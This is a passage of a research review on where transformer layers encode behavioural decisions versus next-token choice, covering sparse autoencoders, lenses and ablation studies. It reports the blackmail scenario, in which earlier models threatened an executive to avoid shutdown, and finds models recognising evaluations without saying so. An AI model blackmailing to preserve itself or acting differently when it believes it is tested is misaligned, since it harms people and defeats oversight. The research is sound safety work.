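# Where decisions and token choices sit across transformer layers: evidence from sparse-feature studies

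## Layers, sparse features and the difference between deciding and wording

A large language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. For each token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers (OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96) and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Nearly all current models share one design, the transformer. Interpretability researchers, who study how such networks compute their outputs, have long tried to work out which layers do what. They want to know at what depth it becomes settled that a model will decline a request, flatter a user or abandon a line of reasoning, and whether the next word is settled at the same depth or in a later layer.

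### One token's path through the model

*Plato’s Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "The capital of Germany is", which a model completes with "Berlin". The model first converts the last token, "is", into a vector by looking it up in an embedding table, which has one vector for each entry in the vocabulary. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps at each token position and that every layer reads from and adds to. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Before the first layer, the stream at "is" holds little more than the identity of that word, and nothing about Germany.

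Each layer makes two updates. Attention heads, working in parallel, copy information from the streams at earlier positions into the current one, which is how anything about "Germany" reaches the position of "is". Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that handles one position at a time, computes something from the stream as it now stands. Both add their results to what is already there. With x for the stream at one position:

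x ← x + attention(x, streams at earlier positions)

x ← x + MLP(x)

After the last layer, the stream equals the original embedding plus the sum of everything the layers added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) builds much of its analysis on this fact. A fixed matrix, the unembedding, turns the final stream into one score per token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, so adding 1 to a token's score multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. The software draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next position. Attention at the new position can copy from what the middle layers computed several tokens earlier, but only the chosen token passes from later layers back to earlier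 ones, by re-entering at the bottom of the stack.

Because layers add to the stream, later layers can read what an earlier one contributed. A direction is a fixed pattern across the stream's dimensions, and a dot product measures how much of that pattern a stream contains. If layer 10 adds 5 units along some direction, layer 30 can still read those 5 units unless a layer in between adds to them or cancels them. Cancellation does seem to occur, as Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads clear space by writing the negative of what they read. In 2024, *Talking Heads* traced communication between layers in two language models, in which some layers wrote into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read from them.

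In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) moved the outputs of individual neurons to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. They also list several earlier studies in which representations appeared to change from layer to layer, so it is safer to treat a direction's meaning as only approximately constant.

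This persistence makes information in the stream easy to read but hard to interpret. If a researcher finds a direction for "decline" at layer 20, that shows only that the information is present there. An earlier layer may have written it, and the layers that act on it may come much later.

Layer numbers are also hard to compare across models. Layer 24 is halfway up a 48-layer model but only a quarter of the way up the 96-layer GPT-3. Researchers therefore often give relative depth, a layer's position as a fraction of the model's total. For example, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) samples 25 evenly spaced layers of Anthropic's Claude models and numbers them from 0 to 100, so "layer 50" is the midpoint of a model of any size.

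### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Many of a model's neurons respond to unrelated inputs, which makes them difficult to study even though they are the obvious units to start with. Shone and Dunlap show a neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both for a prompt about a password-cracking tool and for a prompt about the author of a Gospel. The neuron promotes the token "John" in both cases, which explains the pairing. The usual explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated inputs is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction nearly at right angles to the others. Any one passage involves only a few of those concepts, so they seldom interfere.

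A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers train to undo this packing. It takes an activation x from one place in the model, usually the residual stream at a chosen layer, and rebuilds it from a few active units out of a very large set. An encoder computes how active each unit i is:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the pattern to which the unit responds, cᵢ sets a threshold, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A decoder then adds up the directions dᵢ of the active units, each in proportion to its activity, plus a constant vector b:

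x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the following loss small, on average over a great many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

The squared term penalises bad reconstruction, and the term with λ penalises activity, which pushes most units to exactly zero on any given input. The λ term includes the length of each dᵢ because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking every activity and lengthening every direction to compensate. The primer in *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) explains a common variant that drops this penalty and keeps only the K largest activities. A unit together with its direction dᵢ is called a feature, or in some papers a latent.

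The formulas above follow *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on activations from halfway through Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, roughly 65% of which were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, and others tracked sycophancy, deception and power-seeking.

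SAEs have also failed to outperform simpler methods in some tests. Peng and colleagues review an evaluation on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers that used SAE features did no better than classifiers that used the raw activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B. They argue that SAEs are weaker for acting on concepts the researcher has already specified, but strong for finding concepts that nobody specified in advance. Finding out what a given layer contains, without guessing first, is a task of the second kind.

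A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it reconstructs an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input. Its features therefore represent parts of a computation, while an SAE's features represent the contents of the stream at one point. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads from the stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When these features replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of a varied set of test prompts. Because a cross-layer feature reads at one layer but can take effect at several, it is harder to say which layer it belongs to.

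### Reading the stream and changing it

The simplest way to read an intermediate layer is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the layer's activation as if it were final to produce a ranked list of tokens. The same method works on a feature direction. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) applied it to features of an OpenAI model that had learned harmful behaviour from inaccurate health advice, and found features whose closest tokens included "outrage", "fraudulent" and "immoral".

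The logit lens assumes that a direction in a middle layer means the same thing as it would in the final layer. Gurnee and colleagues judge this assumption reasonable for late layers and increasingly poor for earlier ones. Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, applies an extra matrix for each layer before the unembedding. The matrix describes how a small change in the residual stream at that layer changes the final stream, at the same position and at later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers and diverge below them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, have since refined the Jacobian lens by fitting separate matrices to clusters of activations and giving little weight to clusters that yield poor readings. An unreadable result from an early layer may therefore be a fault of the lens, since the content could be there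 in a form that the lens does not recover.

Reading shows what is present. To find out what depends on it, researchers intervene while the model runs.

Steering adds a direction v to the stream during generation, x ← x + αv, where α sets the strength, to see how the model's behaviour changes. When Anthropic steered a model along the Golden Gate Bridge direction, the model mentioned the bridge in all its answers. Ablation removes a feature's contribution from the stream, or replaces it with its average over many prompts, and whatever then goes wrong presumably depended on the feature. Dupre la Tour and Mossing define a feature's causal role by replacing it with its average, since this compares the feature's actual level with a typical one.

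Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. In the prompt about capitals, Cheng and colleagues replace the model's state at "Germany" with its state at "France". If the answer flips from "Berlin" to "Paris", the copied state carried the country's identity in a form that the remaining layers could use. Across 12 models, swapping in the model's own state succeeded at a median rate of 55%. The main experiment, which moved states between different models after a rotation and a rescaling, reached 41%. So even within a single model, one state at one layer does not always carry the whole fact.

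An SAE can have millions of features, and ablating each one would need a separate run of the model. Researchers therefore often start with attribution, a gradient-based estimate of how much a feature contributed to an output.

### Deciding and wording

Here, a behavioural decision is a property of the whole response, such as declining or agreeing, that many wordings would share. Token selection is the choice of the next token from those that would carry out the same behaviour. The word "decision" is not a claim about whether the model deliberates.

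An invented example shows the difference between deciding and wording. A user asks a model to forge a doctor's note. The model may open a refusal with "I'm sorry", "I can't" or "Unfortunately", or a forged note with "Sure" or "Here is". For simplicity, each opening counts as a single token. The middle columns of the table show the same model after two different interventions.

| Opening | Original | Wording changed | Decision changed |
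|---|---|---|---|
| I'm sorry | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| I can't | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Unfortunately | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| All declining openings | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Sure | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Here is | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| All complying openings | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The decision to decline is measured by the total probability of all the declining openings, which is 0.90 in the original model. The token choice is how that total is divided, with half going to "I'm sorry", 30% to "I can't" and 20% to "Unfortunately". Each opening's probability is the total times its share, so "Unfortunately" has a probability of 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18.

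When only the wording changes, "Unfortunately" becomes the most likely opening, but the model still refuses nine times in ten. When only the decision changes, the model complies nine times in ten, but its refusals still split 50:30:20 among the same openings. The change of decision adds about 4.4 to the scores of both "Sure" and "Here is", which multiplies the odds of complying by 81. The change of wording raises one refusal opening at the expense of another. Different directions in the residual stream could produce these two effects at the same depth, so experiments are needed to find out whether they appear at different depths.

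A reply can begin with "Sure" and turn into a refusal two sentences later, so first-token probabilities are only a proxy for behaviour, and careful researchers grade whole responses. Features also don't always divide cleanly into deciding and wording. Ameisen and colleagues prompted their 18-layer model with a fictional name, "The National Digital Analytics Group", followed by an open bracket and the letter N, and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". They found a "say DAG" feature, which promotes that one token, and "in an acronym" features, which would fit any acronym. The acronym features also raised the score of "DAG" directly, without passing through the "say DAG" feature.

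The claim examined here is that middle layers represent the behavioural decision and late layers determine the specific next token. No single experiment established it. Researchers have pieced it together from SAE features, attribution, steering and lens readings, mostly in different models and for different behaviours, and the evidence for each half is separate. For the half about tokens, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) compares feature directions with the unembedding and finds almost no alignment in early layers and increasing alignment with depth. This is expected if late features promote particular tokens, but alignment alone does not prove that they determine which token the model outputs.

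The results in *ScopeSAE* (2026) fit less well. The paper describes a method that picks, for each token, the layer whose state is most relevant to predicting the next one. The layers it picked matched the conventional picture of what each layer does far less closely than that picture would predict. Features for word families came mostly from shallow layers, but 34.8% came from deep ones. Features for token-level and syntactic patterns, which convention places in shallow layers, came from deep layers more often than from any other band (40.1%). This last figure fits the idea that tokens come late, but the spread across layers is evidence against a sharp division of labour. The paper attributes the mismatch to the fact that the conventional picture describes averages over many tokens, which can be accurate for a layer overall but wrong for a particular token.

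The answer matters in practice because people now check deployed models by inspecting their activations, and they must choose which layer to inspect. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports growing concern that a model's outputs and written reasoning will reveal less as more of its thinking goes unverbalised, and argues that this makes monitors that read activations more urgent. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translated activations into text while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this. If decisions do sit in the middle layers, a monitor on the last few layers would mostly pick up the next word, which the auditor can see anyway. The choice can also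 matter within the middle and later layers. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, in six layers of Gemma-2. It found that different kinds of sycophancy were easiest to tell apart at layer 18, while the signal that drove each kind was most concentrated at layer 22. An auditor would therefore read layer 18 to identify the kind of sycophancy, but would have better reason to intervene at layer 22 to suppress it.

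## The view that middle layers decide and late layers choose the words

By the last layer, the residual stream must be in the one form that the unembedding can turn into useful token scores. A decision to decline doesn't have to be in that form, because "I'm sorry", "I can't" and "Unfortunately" would all carry it out, and it matters to the fiftieth word of the reply as much as to the first. Working out the refusal separately for each wording would repeat the same computation many times. A model can avoid this by writing the decision into the stream once and letting later layers combine it with grammar and the sentence so far to pick a word.

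Attention is another reason to do this early. A head can copy only information that was already in the residual stream at earlier positions when its layer began. Every head above the midpoint, at every later position, can therefore use a decision written at the midpoint, but no head can copy one that first appears in the final layer.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, makes a similar argument in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of reviews that Anthropic requested. His example is the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model looks up basketball, Chicago and other facts about him before the later words show which fact is relevant. Since many later computations might use "basketball", it makes sense for all of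 them to read it from one consistent direction, much as programmers give shared code a single interface. Nanda adds that a concept used by only one later computation need not use the shared direction.

This makes a division of labour plausible. It does not say how sharp the division is or at what depth it falls.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues (2024) proposed an early version of the view in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They took trained models from several families and either removed a layer, so that the residual stream passed that point unchanged, or swapped two neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Performance fell most when the changes were near the start or at the very end, and little when they were in the middle.

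From these results and further measurements they hypothesised four stages:

- **Detokenization.** Early layers join word pieces and neighbouring words into units with a meaning of their own.
- **Feature engineering.** The next layers build and refine features about the entities and the task at hand.
- **Prediction ensembling.** From roughly the middle of the model, the stream becomes more aligned with the vocabulary, and many components each nudge up plausible next tokens.
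- **Residual sharpening.** The last layers clear away leftover features that would blur the final probabilities.

Lad and colleagues cautioned that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, and their swapping experiment supports this. If swapping two neighbouring layers does little harm, the layers probably do similar work, and a stage is unlikely to end at any single layer. The experiments measured next-token prediction on ordinary text and did not test refusal or flattery, so reading "feature engineering" as "deciding what to do" is an extrapolation.

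*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) compares what each attention and MLP block adds to the residual stream with the stream itself, in models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 families. Layers in the second half contributed much less than those in the first, with a clear transition between the halves. Skipping a layer in the second half also had a much smaller effect on later computations and on the output. This is expected if late layers mostly adjust the scores of the current token, since little else would depend on what they compute.

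They found no evidence that models used extra depth to combine intermediate results on questions that needed more steps of reasoning. When they fitted linear maps from a shallow model's residual stream to a deeper one's, layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads the same computations over more layers. A small contribution from the second half could therefore reflect choosing words, but it could also reflect any other kind of small correction.

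### A planned rhyme and a shared idea of "large"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study individual computations in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. These graphs trace how features influence one another on a single prompt, but they leave part of the computation unexplained. The researchers tested the graphs by changing features inside the model.

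One prompt gave the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model completed with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. It ended the line with "green" when they added a feature for that word, and it changed the earlier words in the line to fit.

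The next token at the line break was "His", so the stream there held something that the immediate output did not express. But "rabbit" is itself a word, so the experiment shows a model choosing one token well before the others. This is a decision only in the loose sense that many different lines could end in "rabbit".

Another experiment in the same study separates content from wording more clearly. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features near the start and end of the model were mostly specific to one language, while many in the middle, including those for smallness and for the idea of an opposite, were shared by all three. Replacing the "opposite" features with "synonym" ones produced a synonym of "small" in each language. Replacing the "small" features with "hot" ones produced each language's word for "cold", and changing the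 language features produced the same meaning in another language. Meaning and language could therefore change independently, as the decision and the wording did in the example of the forged doctor's note. However, this experiment tested the meaning of a single word, which is very different from a disposition to refuse.

### How the Jacobian lens works

The most detailed evidence for the view comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. Its main instrument is the Jacobian lens, which uses this matrix for each layer ℓ:

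J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over prompts and over positions t and t′ ≥ t

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The derivative is a grid of numbers, each giving the change in one dimension of the final stream for a tiny change in one dimension of the stream at layer ℓ. Each of the thousand prompts is 128 tokens long. To read an activation h, the researchers let this matrix stand in for all the remaining layers and then apply the model's usual last steps:

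lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

W is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the model's own rescaling of the final residual stream. If J(ℓ) were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

The averaging is meant to separate what a direction generally means from its effect on a single prompt. For example, a nudge towards "spider" in a middle layer raises the score of "8" on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", but it would not on most other text. Over a thousand prompts, such prompt-specific effects largely average out, leaving a general tendency to make the model say "spider" at some point.

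Each row of W · J(ℓ) is a direction in the stream that corresponds to one token, so researchers can use the lens to edit the stream as well as read it. Gurnee and colleagues swap "spider" for "ant" by measuring how much of each direction the stream contains and exchanging the two amounts. They change nothing else, and the model then answers "6".

### Noise, workspace and output

In one demonstration, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They applied the lens partway through "crookedly", at the letters "ook". At intermediate layers the top tokens included "fruit", "thinking" and "imagery", and "orange" ranked first over a range of layers. In the final layers the readout switched to "edly", the token the model was about to write.

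Over many texts, Gurnee and colleagues found three bands of layers with this pattern, on their scale from 0 to 100. The readouts are mostly noise up to about layer 38. The researchers call the layers from there to about layer 92 the "workspace", after a neuroscience theory that the brain broadcasts a small set of mental contents to many processes. They call the remaining layers "motor", by analogy with commands to muscles. Several measurements change near these boundaries.

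| Measurement | Before about layer 38 | About 38 to 92 | After about 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the top tokens include the model's next token | Almost never | Rises slowly | Jumps steeply |
| How sharply the readout peaks on a few tokens | Hardly at all | Sharply | Less sharply |
| Whether the same top token persists at nearby positions | Near chance | Well above chance | Falls back towards chance |
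| Share of the stream's dimensions that the token directions span | Small | Most of them | Slightly more |

The persistence measurement bears most directly on the distinction between deciding and choosing words. A decision should persist while the words change, and the top token in the workspace often does persist from one position to the next. In the last layers, the top token changes with each word.

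The boundaries are approximate. The 25 sampled layers are about four points apart on this scale, so only two are beyond layer 92. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the sampling makes the transitions look sharper than they are, and that the change is more gradual in some models.

The motor band is also much thinner than Lad and colleagues' account suggests, in which the stream turns towards the vocabulary from about the midpoint. The two findings are easier to reconcile if we separate the stream's form from its content. From about layer 62 the plain logit lens also begins to give useful readouts, so by then the stream is closer to the form that the unembedding requires. But the words in those readouts often represent intermediate ideas, and the next token becomes dominant only near the end.

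### Changing what the workspace holds

Readouts alone cannot show that the model uses what the lens finds. Of the paper's many interventions, one on a gambling task comes closest to separating a decision from a token. The prompt gave Sonnet 4.5 a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, and said that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. It then told the model to consider whether to repeat or switch, and to answer with one letter. At the full stop ending the prompt, the lens gave "repeat" and "continuation" in the happy version, and "switch" and "change" in the sad one. When the researchers swapped these contents between the two prompts, the answer changed from A to B in the happy version and from B to A in the sad one.

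"Repeat" would mean B after a different history, so the workspace held the strategy separately from the letter used to carry it out. Nanda found this example particularly compelling and could not think of a good alternative explanation. However, it is a single pair of prompts, and both strategy names appear in the prompt.

The evidence on factual questions is broader. Gurnee and colleagues wrote 50 prompts like the one about the spider, where the model must work out an unstated fact to reach its answer. Swapping that fact for another put the corresponding new answer first in 54% of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate fact took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answers. This suggests that the "spider" direction didn't work only because it already contained some "8", since both swaps should then have taken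 effect at the same depth.

A further experiment compared early and late workspace layers. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a sentence that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked it either to name the country or to name a country that the sentence was not describing. Across 63 such items, removing the implied concept's direction in the late layers (75 to 92) made the model less likely to say the concept under either instruction. Removing it in the early layers (38 to 54) barely changed how often the model named the concept when asked to, but made the model about five times as likely to say it when asked for a different one. Removing the direction of another concept of the same kind had a much weaker effect.

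The "France" direction seems to help the model decide what to say in the earlier layers and to promote the word itself in the later ones. This fits the two-part view well. But layers 75 to 92 still belong to the workspace, the band that is supposed to hold decisions, so preparation to say a particular word apparently begins there, well before the motor layers.

Another experiment removed the ten most active token directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for tokens already among the model's ten most likely outputs. Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently and did about as well as before at classifying sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions. On questions that needed an unstated intermediate fact, its accuracy fell almost to zero under the heaviest version of the intervention. The model can evidently produce well-formed text without much of what the workspace normally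 supplies.

That independence also limits the view. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace. Asked for the language, the model said French, and asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when the task was to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Writing in Spanish is a behavioural decision in the sense used here, and the swap did not change it. The model may keep that decision elsewhere in the same middle layers, in a form the lens does not capture. Either way, reading "Spanish" in the workspace did not identify what controlled the language of the reply.

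### The blackmail scenario

The experiment closest to a safety-relevant decision uses a scenario from earlier Anthropic research. Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that finds messages revealing an executive's affair and learns that the same executive plans to shut it down that day. Some earlier Claude models threatened blackmail in this situation, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary published with the paper. Sonnet 4.5 did not. While it was still reading the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional".

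Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions of 28 tokens connected with artificiality, including "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", at the workspace layers and at every position. They ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each, with and without the ablation. With it, the model's written reasoning called the situation a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%), up from none. In most of the other runs it still declined, often on the ground that blackmail is wrong whatever its situation.

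The result appears to show a judgement in the middle layers ("this is a test") shaping a decision about the whole response, but the judgement could affect that decision either directly or through the words the model writes. Nanda calls the experiment confounded because removing the "fake" and "scenario" directions may simply stop the model from producing such words. The model's written reasoning becomes input for the text that follows, so the absence of "this is a test" from that reasoning may be enough to change the behaviour.

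The paper's figures offer some evidence that not mentioning a test doesn't by itself explain the ablated model's blackmail rate. Before the ablation, about 29% of the runs, or roughly 52, never mentioned a test, and none of them led to blackmail. At the ablated model's rate, about four of them would have. Nanda makes the same point without the arithmetic and expects that some real effect remains. The numbers are small, though, and the runs come from only six prompts.

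Suppressing an SAE feature whose closest lens tokens included "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious" cut the number of runs in which the model called the scenario a test from 28 of 50 to 10 of 50. This also supports the link between the internal representation and what the model writes, but it does not settle which of them drives the blackmail. Ablating only layers 38 to 54 would be a better test, because ablating those layers in the country-naming experiment left the model able to say the word.

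### Concepts without a token

The lens can only label concepts with single tokens. In the blackmail transcripts, "blackmail" appears as the fragment "black", and the reader has to guess the rest. Many decisions can't be named in one word. For example, "decline, but offer a safer alternative" could be a single direction in the residual stream and still appear in the readout as loosely related words, or not appear at all.

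The failure rate varies by type of word. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country for another in prompts about capitals, languages and similar facts, the answer changed to match in 42 of 48 trials. When they swapped number words, it did so in none of 48. They suggest that the model may compute with small numbers outside the workspace, or may represent them in directions that do not match the tokens. At any layer, the token directions account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations, so the lens misses most of what the middle layers contain.

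A "template lens" gets round the restriction. It covers about 12,700 common words of any length and is built from the model's average state just before each word would naturally appear. Using the lens to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven in a question about the composer of *Swan Lake* changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". The same swap failed when it used the first fragment of each name.

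This objection only slightly weakens the claim that middle layers hold decisions, because a lens that misses concepts will tend to understate what a layer represents, and an ablation that removes only part of a concept will tend to understate its influence. The objection is more serious for conclusions based on a concept's absence from a readout. For example, the model may still have decided to refuse even if "refuse" is missing from a readout at layer 60.

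### A lens tied to the output

A more serious objection is that the lens itself produces part of the steep rise after layer 92, in the motor layers. The lens measures effects on the final stream, so when the source layer is the final one, J is the identity matrix and the readout is the model's prediction. Just below that layer, little computation remains, so J is close to the identity. The readout must therefore approach the model's next-token prediction near the end of any transformer, however the model organises its decisions. Gurnee and colleagues assume this when they reason about the last layer.

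Nothing in the construction of the Jacobian lens prevents the next token from filling the middle layers' readouts from layer 40 onwards, but mostly it did not. The choice of lens also affects this result. The Jacobian lens averages over later positions, so it favours what the model might say eventually over what it will say next, and it is the worst of the three lenses compared at predicting the next token.

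The tuned lens fits a map for each layer to match the model's final prediction. On a prompt where the Jacobian lens shows "color" and "Mars" before the answer "red", the tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38. The Jacobian lens paper argues that the tuned lens infers the likely answer from clues in the stream and skips the steps the model actually takes. The paper's interventions support this explanation, since ablating the Jacobian lens's directions on such questions disturbed the output about twice as much as ablating those of either other lens. Still, the stream at layer 38 evidently contains enough information for a decent guess at the word, so the claim that the model has not yet chosen it is an interpretation.

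Evidence that doesn't depend on the lens is therefore more convincing, and there is a good test of this kind for the start of the workspace. The researchers fed Sonnet 4.5 a blend of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and varied the proportions. They then measured where the stream lay on the line between its states for the two pure names. In early layers, this position shifted smoothly as the proportions changed. From around layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and jumped between them at a threshold. Dehaene and Naccache, the neuroscientists whose theory inspired much of the work, had suggested a similar test in their first draft, before the paper included this analysis.

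The evidence for where the workspace ends is weaker. On the sum "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the researchers altered Opus 4.5's intermediate values using differences between average activations, again without the lens. Changing 21 affected the answer only around layer 71, changing 42 only around layer 79, and changing the final 49 only in the last few layers. The answer seems to settle late, at least on this sum. The model was still computing it at layer 79, which is hard to call a middle layer.

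Gurnee and colleagues concede that their late boundary was "somewhat post-hoc" and that they have no principled definition separating workspace from motor representations. Next-token predictions sometimes appear in the intermediate band. The researchers also cannot say whether the first third of the model lacks such content or the lens fails there.

Replication by other groups is especially important because the evidence comes from overlapping teams. Gurnee is also an author of the layer-deletion study and of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Nanda and two collaborators rebuilt the lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, Alibaba's open-weight model. The multilingual results replicated for both reading and intervening, and the model showed a moderate ability to maintain a concept internally on request. The results on rhyme planning and arithmetic did not replicate, which Nanda thinks may be because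 the model was weaker or the team made mistakes. On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate fact, possibly because the questions were too easy.

Qwen's layers also fell into bands less cleanly than Claude's. Nanda saw four or five bands in all, including two or three overlapping ones where the paper describes a single workspace. He is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in some shared internal store, but not of every detail the paper gives about its structure, including the evidence on layers.

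## The view that decisions and token choices are spread over depth

The overlapping bands that Nanda found in Qwen, and the small loss in performance from swapping neighbouring layers, also fit the view that neither decisions nor token choices are confined to one band of layers. On this view, many layers contribute to a decision such as refusing, many contribute to choosing the next token, and the layers that matter most differ from token to token.

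It is plausible that decisions are spread over depth because training scores only a model's final predictions, so nothing directly discourages two layers from doing the same work. All layers write to the same residual stream, so a later layer can strengthen a signal from an earlier one. Reusing one early decision in many later computations would be efficient, but a model could also function with the work spread over twenty layers.

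### Redundancy

Suppose a model refuses whenever its residual stream holds at least 4 units along a "decline" direction, and five layers write 1, 2, 4, 2 and 1 units, for a total of 10. Removing any one layer leaves at least 6 units, so the model still refuses. A researcher who ablated one layer at a time would conclude that none of them matters, while one who measured how much each layer writes would find a clear peak at the third. Both measurements would be correct, but the peak is not the location of the decision, because the other four layers write enough for a refusal without the third.

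Removing a single unit can also have a small effect because the code is distributed, with each unit holding only part of a pattern. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) points out that single-unit ablations cannot distinguish this from redundancy, so it counts how many independent patterns are needed to rebuild what a block of units does. At layer 0 of the model it studies, four patterns restored 95% of the block's effect, with roughly 180 units per pattern. At layers 9 and 10, the same reconstruction took about 256 patterns, and no single unit closely matched any of them. These results concern units within a layer, but the same ambiguity arises when researchers remove whole layers.

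### When later layers seem to compensate

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using prompts that required factual recall, and found that they disagreed sharply. The first measure was how much each layer's output directly raised the score of the model's top token. The second was how far that score fell when the researchers replaced the layer's output with the same layer's output from other prompts.

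The second number should be at least as large as the first, since later layers also lose whatever they would have read from the replaced output. It was smaller for most prompts and layers, and the two measures correlated poorly except in late layers. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more than before. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) later found such compensation across ordinary training text, even when only a single attention head was removed, but described it as imperfect and noisy.

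*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers an explanation for this that doesn't require models to keep backup copies. Suppose an early layer adds 10 units to a signal and a later neuron always subtracts 40% of its input, leaving 6. If a researcher deletes the early contribution, the later neuron has nothing to subtract, so the total falls by 6 instead of 10. The later neuron appears to have made up for part of the loss, although it still subtracts 40% of its input, as before.

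To test this, they asked four models whether statements were true or false. They found the one or two neurons in each model that contributed most to the answer, and varied those neurons' signal in steps instead of deleting it. For units that read this signal later on, the contribution to the answer roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the unmodified model and −1 when the key neurons are set to the values they would have for the opposite statement. A backup that switched on only after a failure would produce a flat line followed by a rise. Of the 81 units that the key neurons could influence, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. Of these 68, 52 had a negative slope, meaning they opposed the signal all along. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the results at two intermediate values fairly well.

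This weakens one argument for the distributed view, because apparent compensation does not show that a second copy exists. The key neurons are also a problem for the strongest form of the distributed view, since swapping the values of only one or two neurons removed 53% to 57% of the total effect on the answer. However, their depth differed between models. Llama's single neuron was at layer 18 of 32, a little past halfway, while Qwen's pair was at layers 22 and 24 of 28. Ahmad and colleagues tested only a one-word verdict, so a decision that shapes a whole reply may be less concentrated.

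### Refusal, one layer at a time

A layer-by-layer study of refusal from July 2026 comes closer to that kind of decision. For each of the 32 layers in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it identified a signal that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Single-layer interventions had the largest effect at layer 12, about 38% of the way up. The study then compared disrupting the signal throughout the model with disrupting it everywhere except layer 12.

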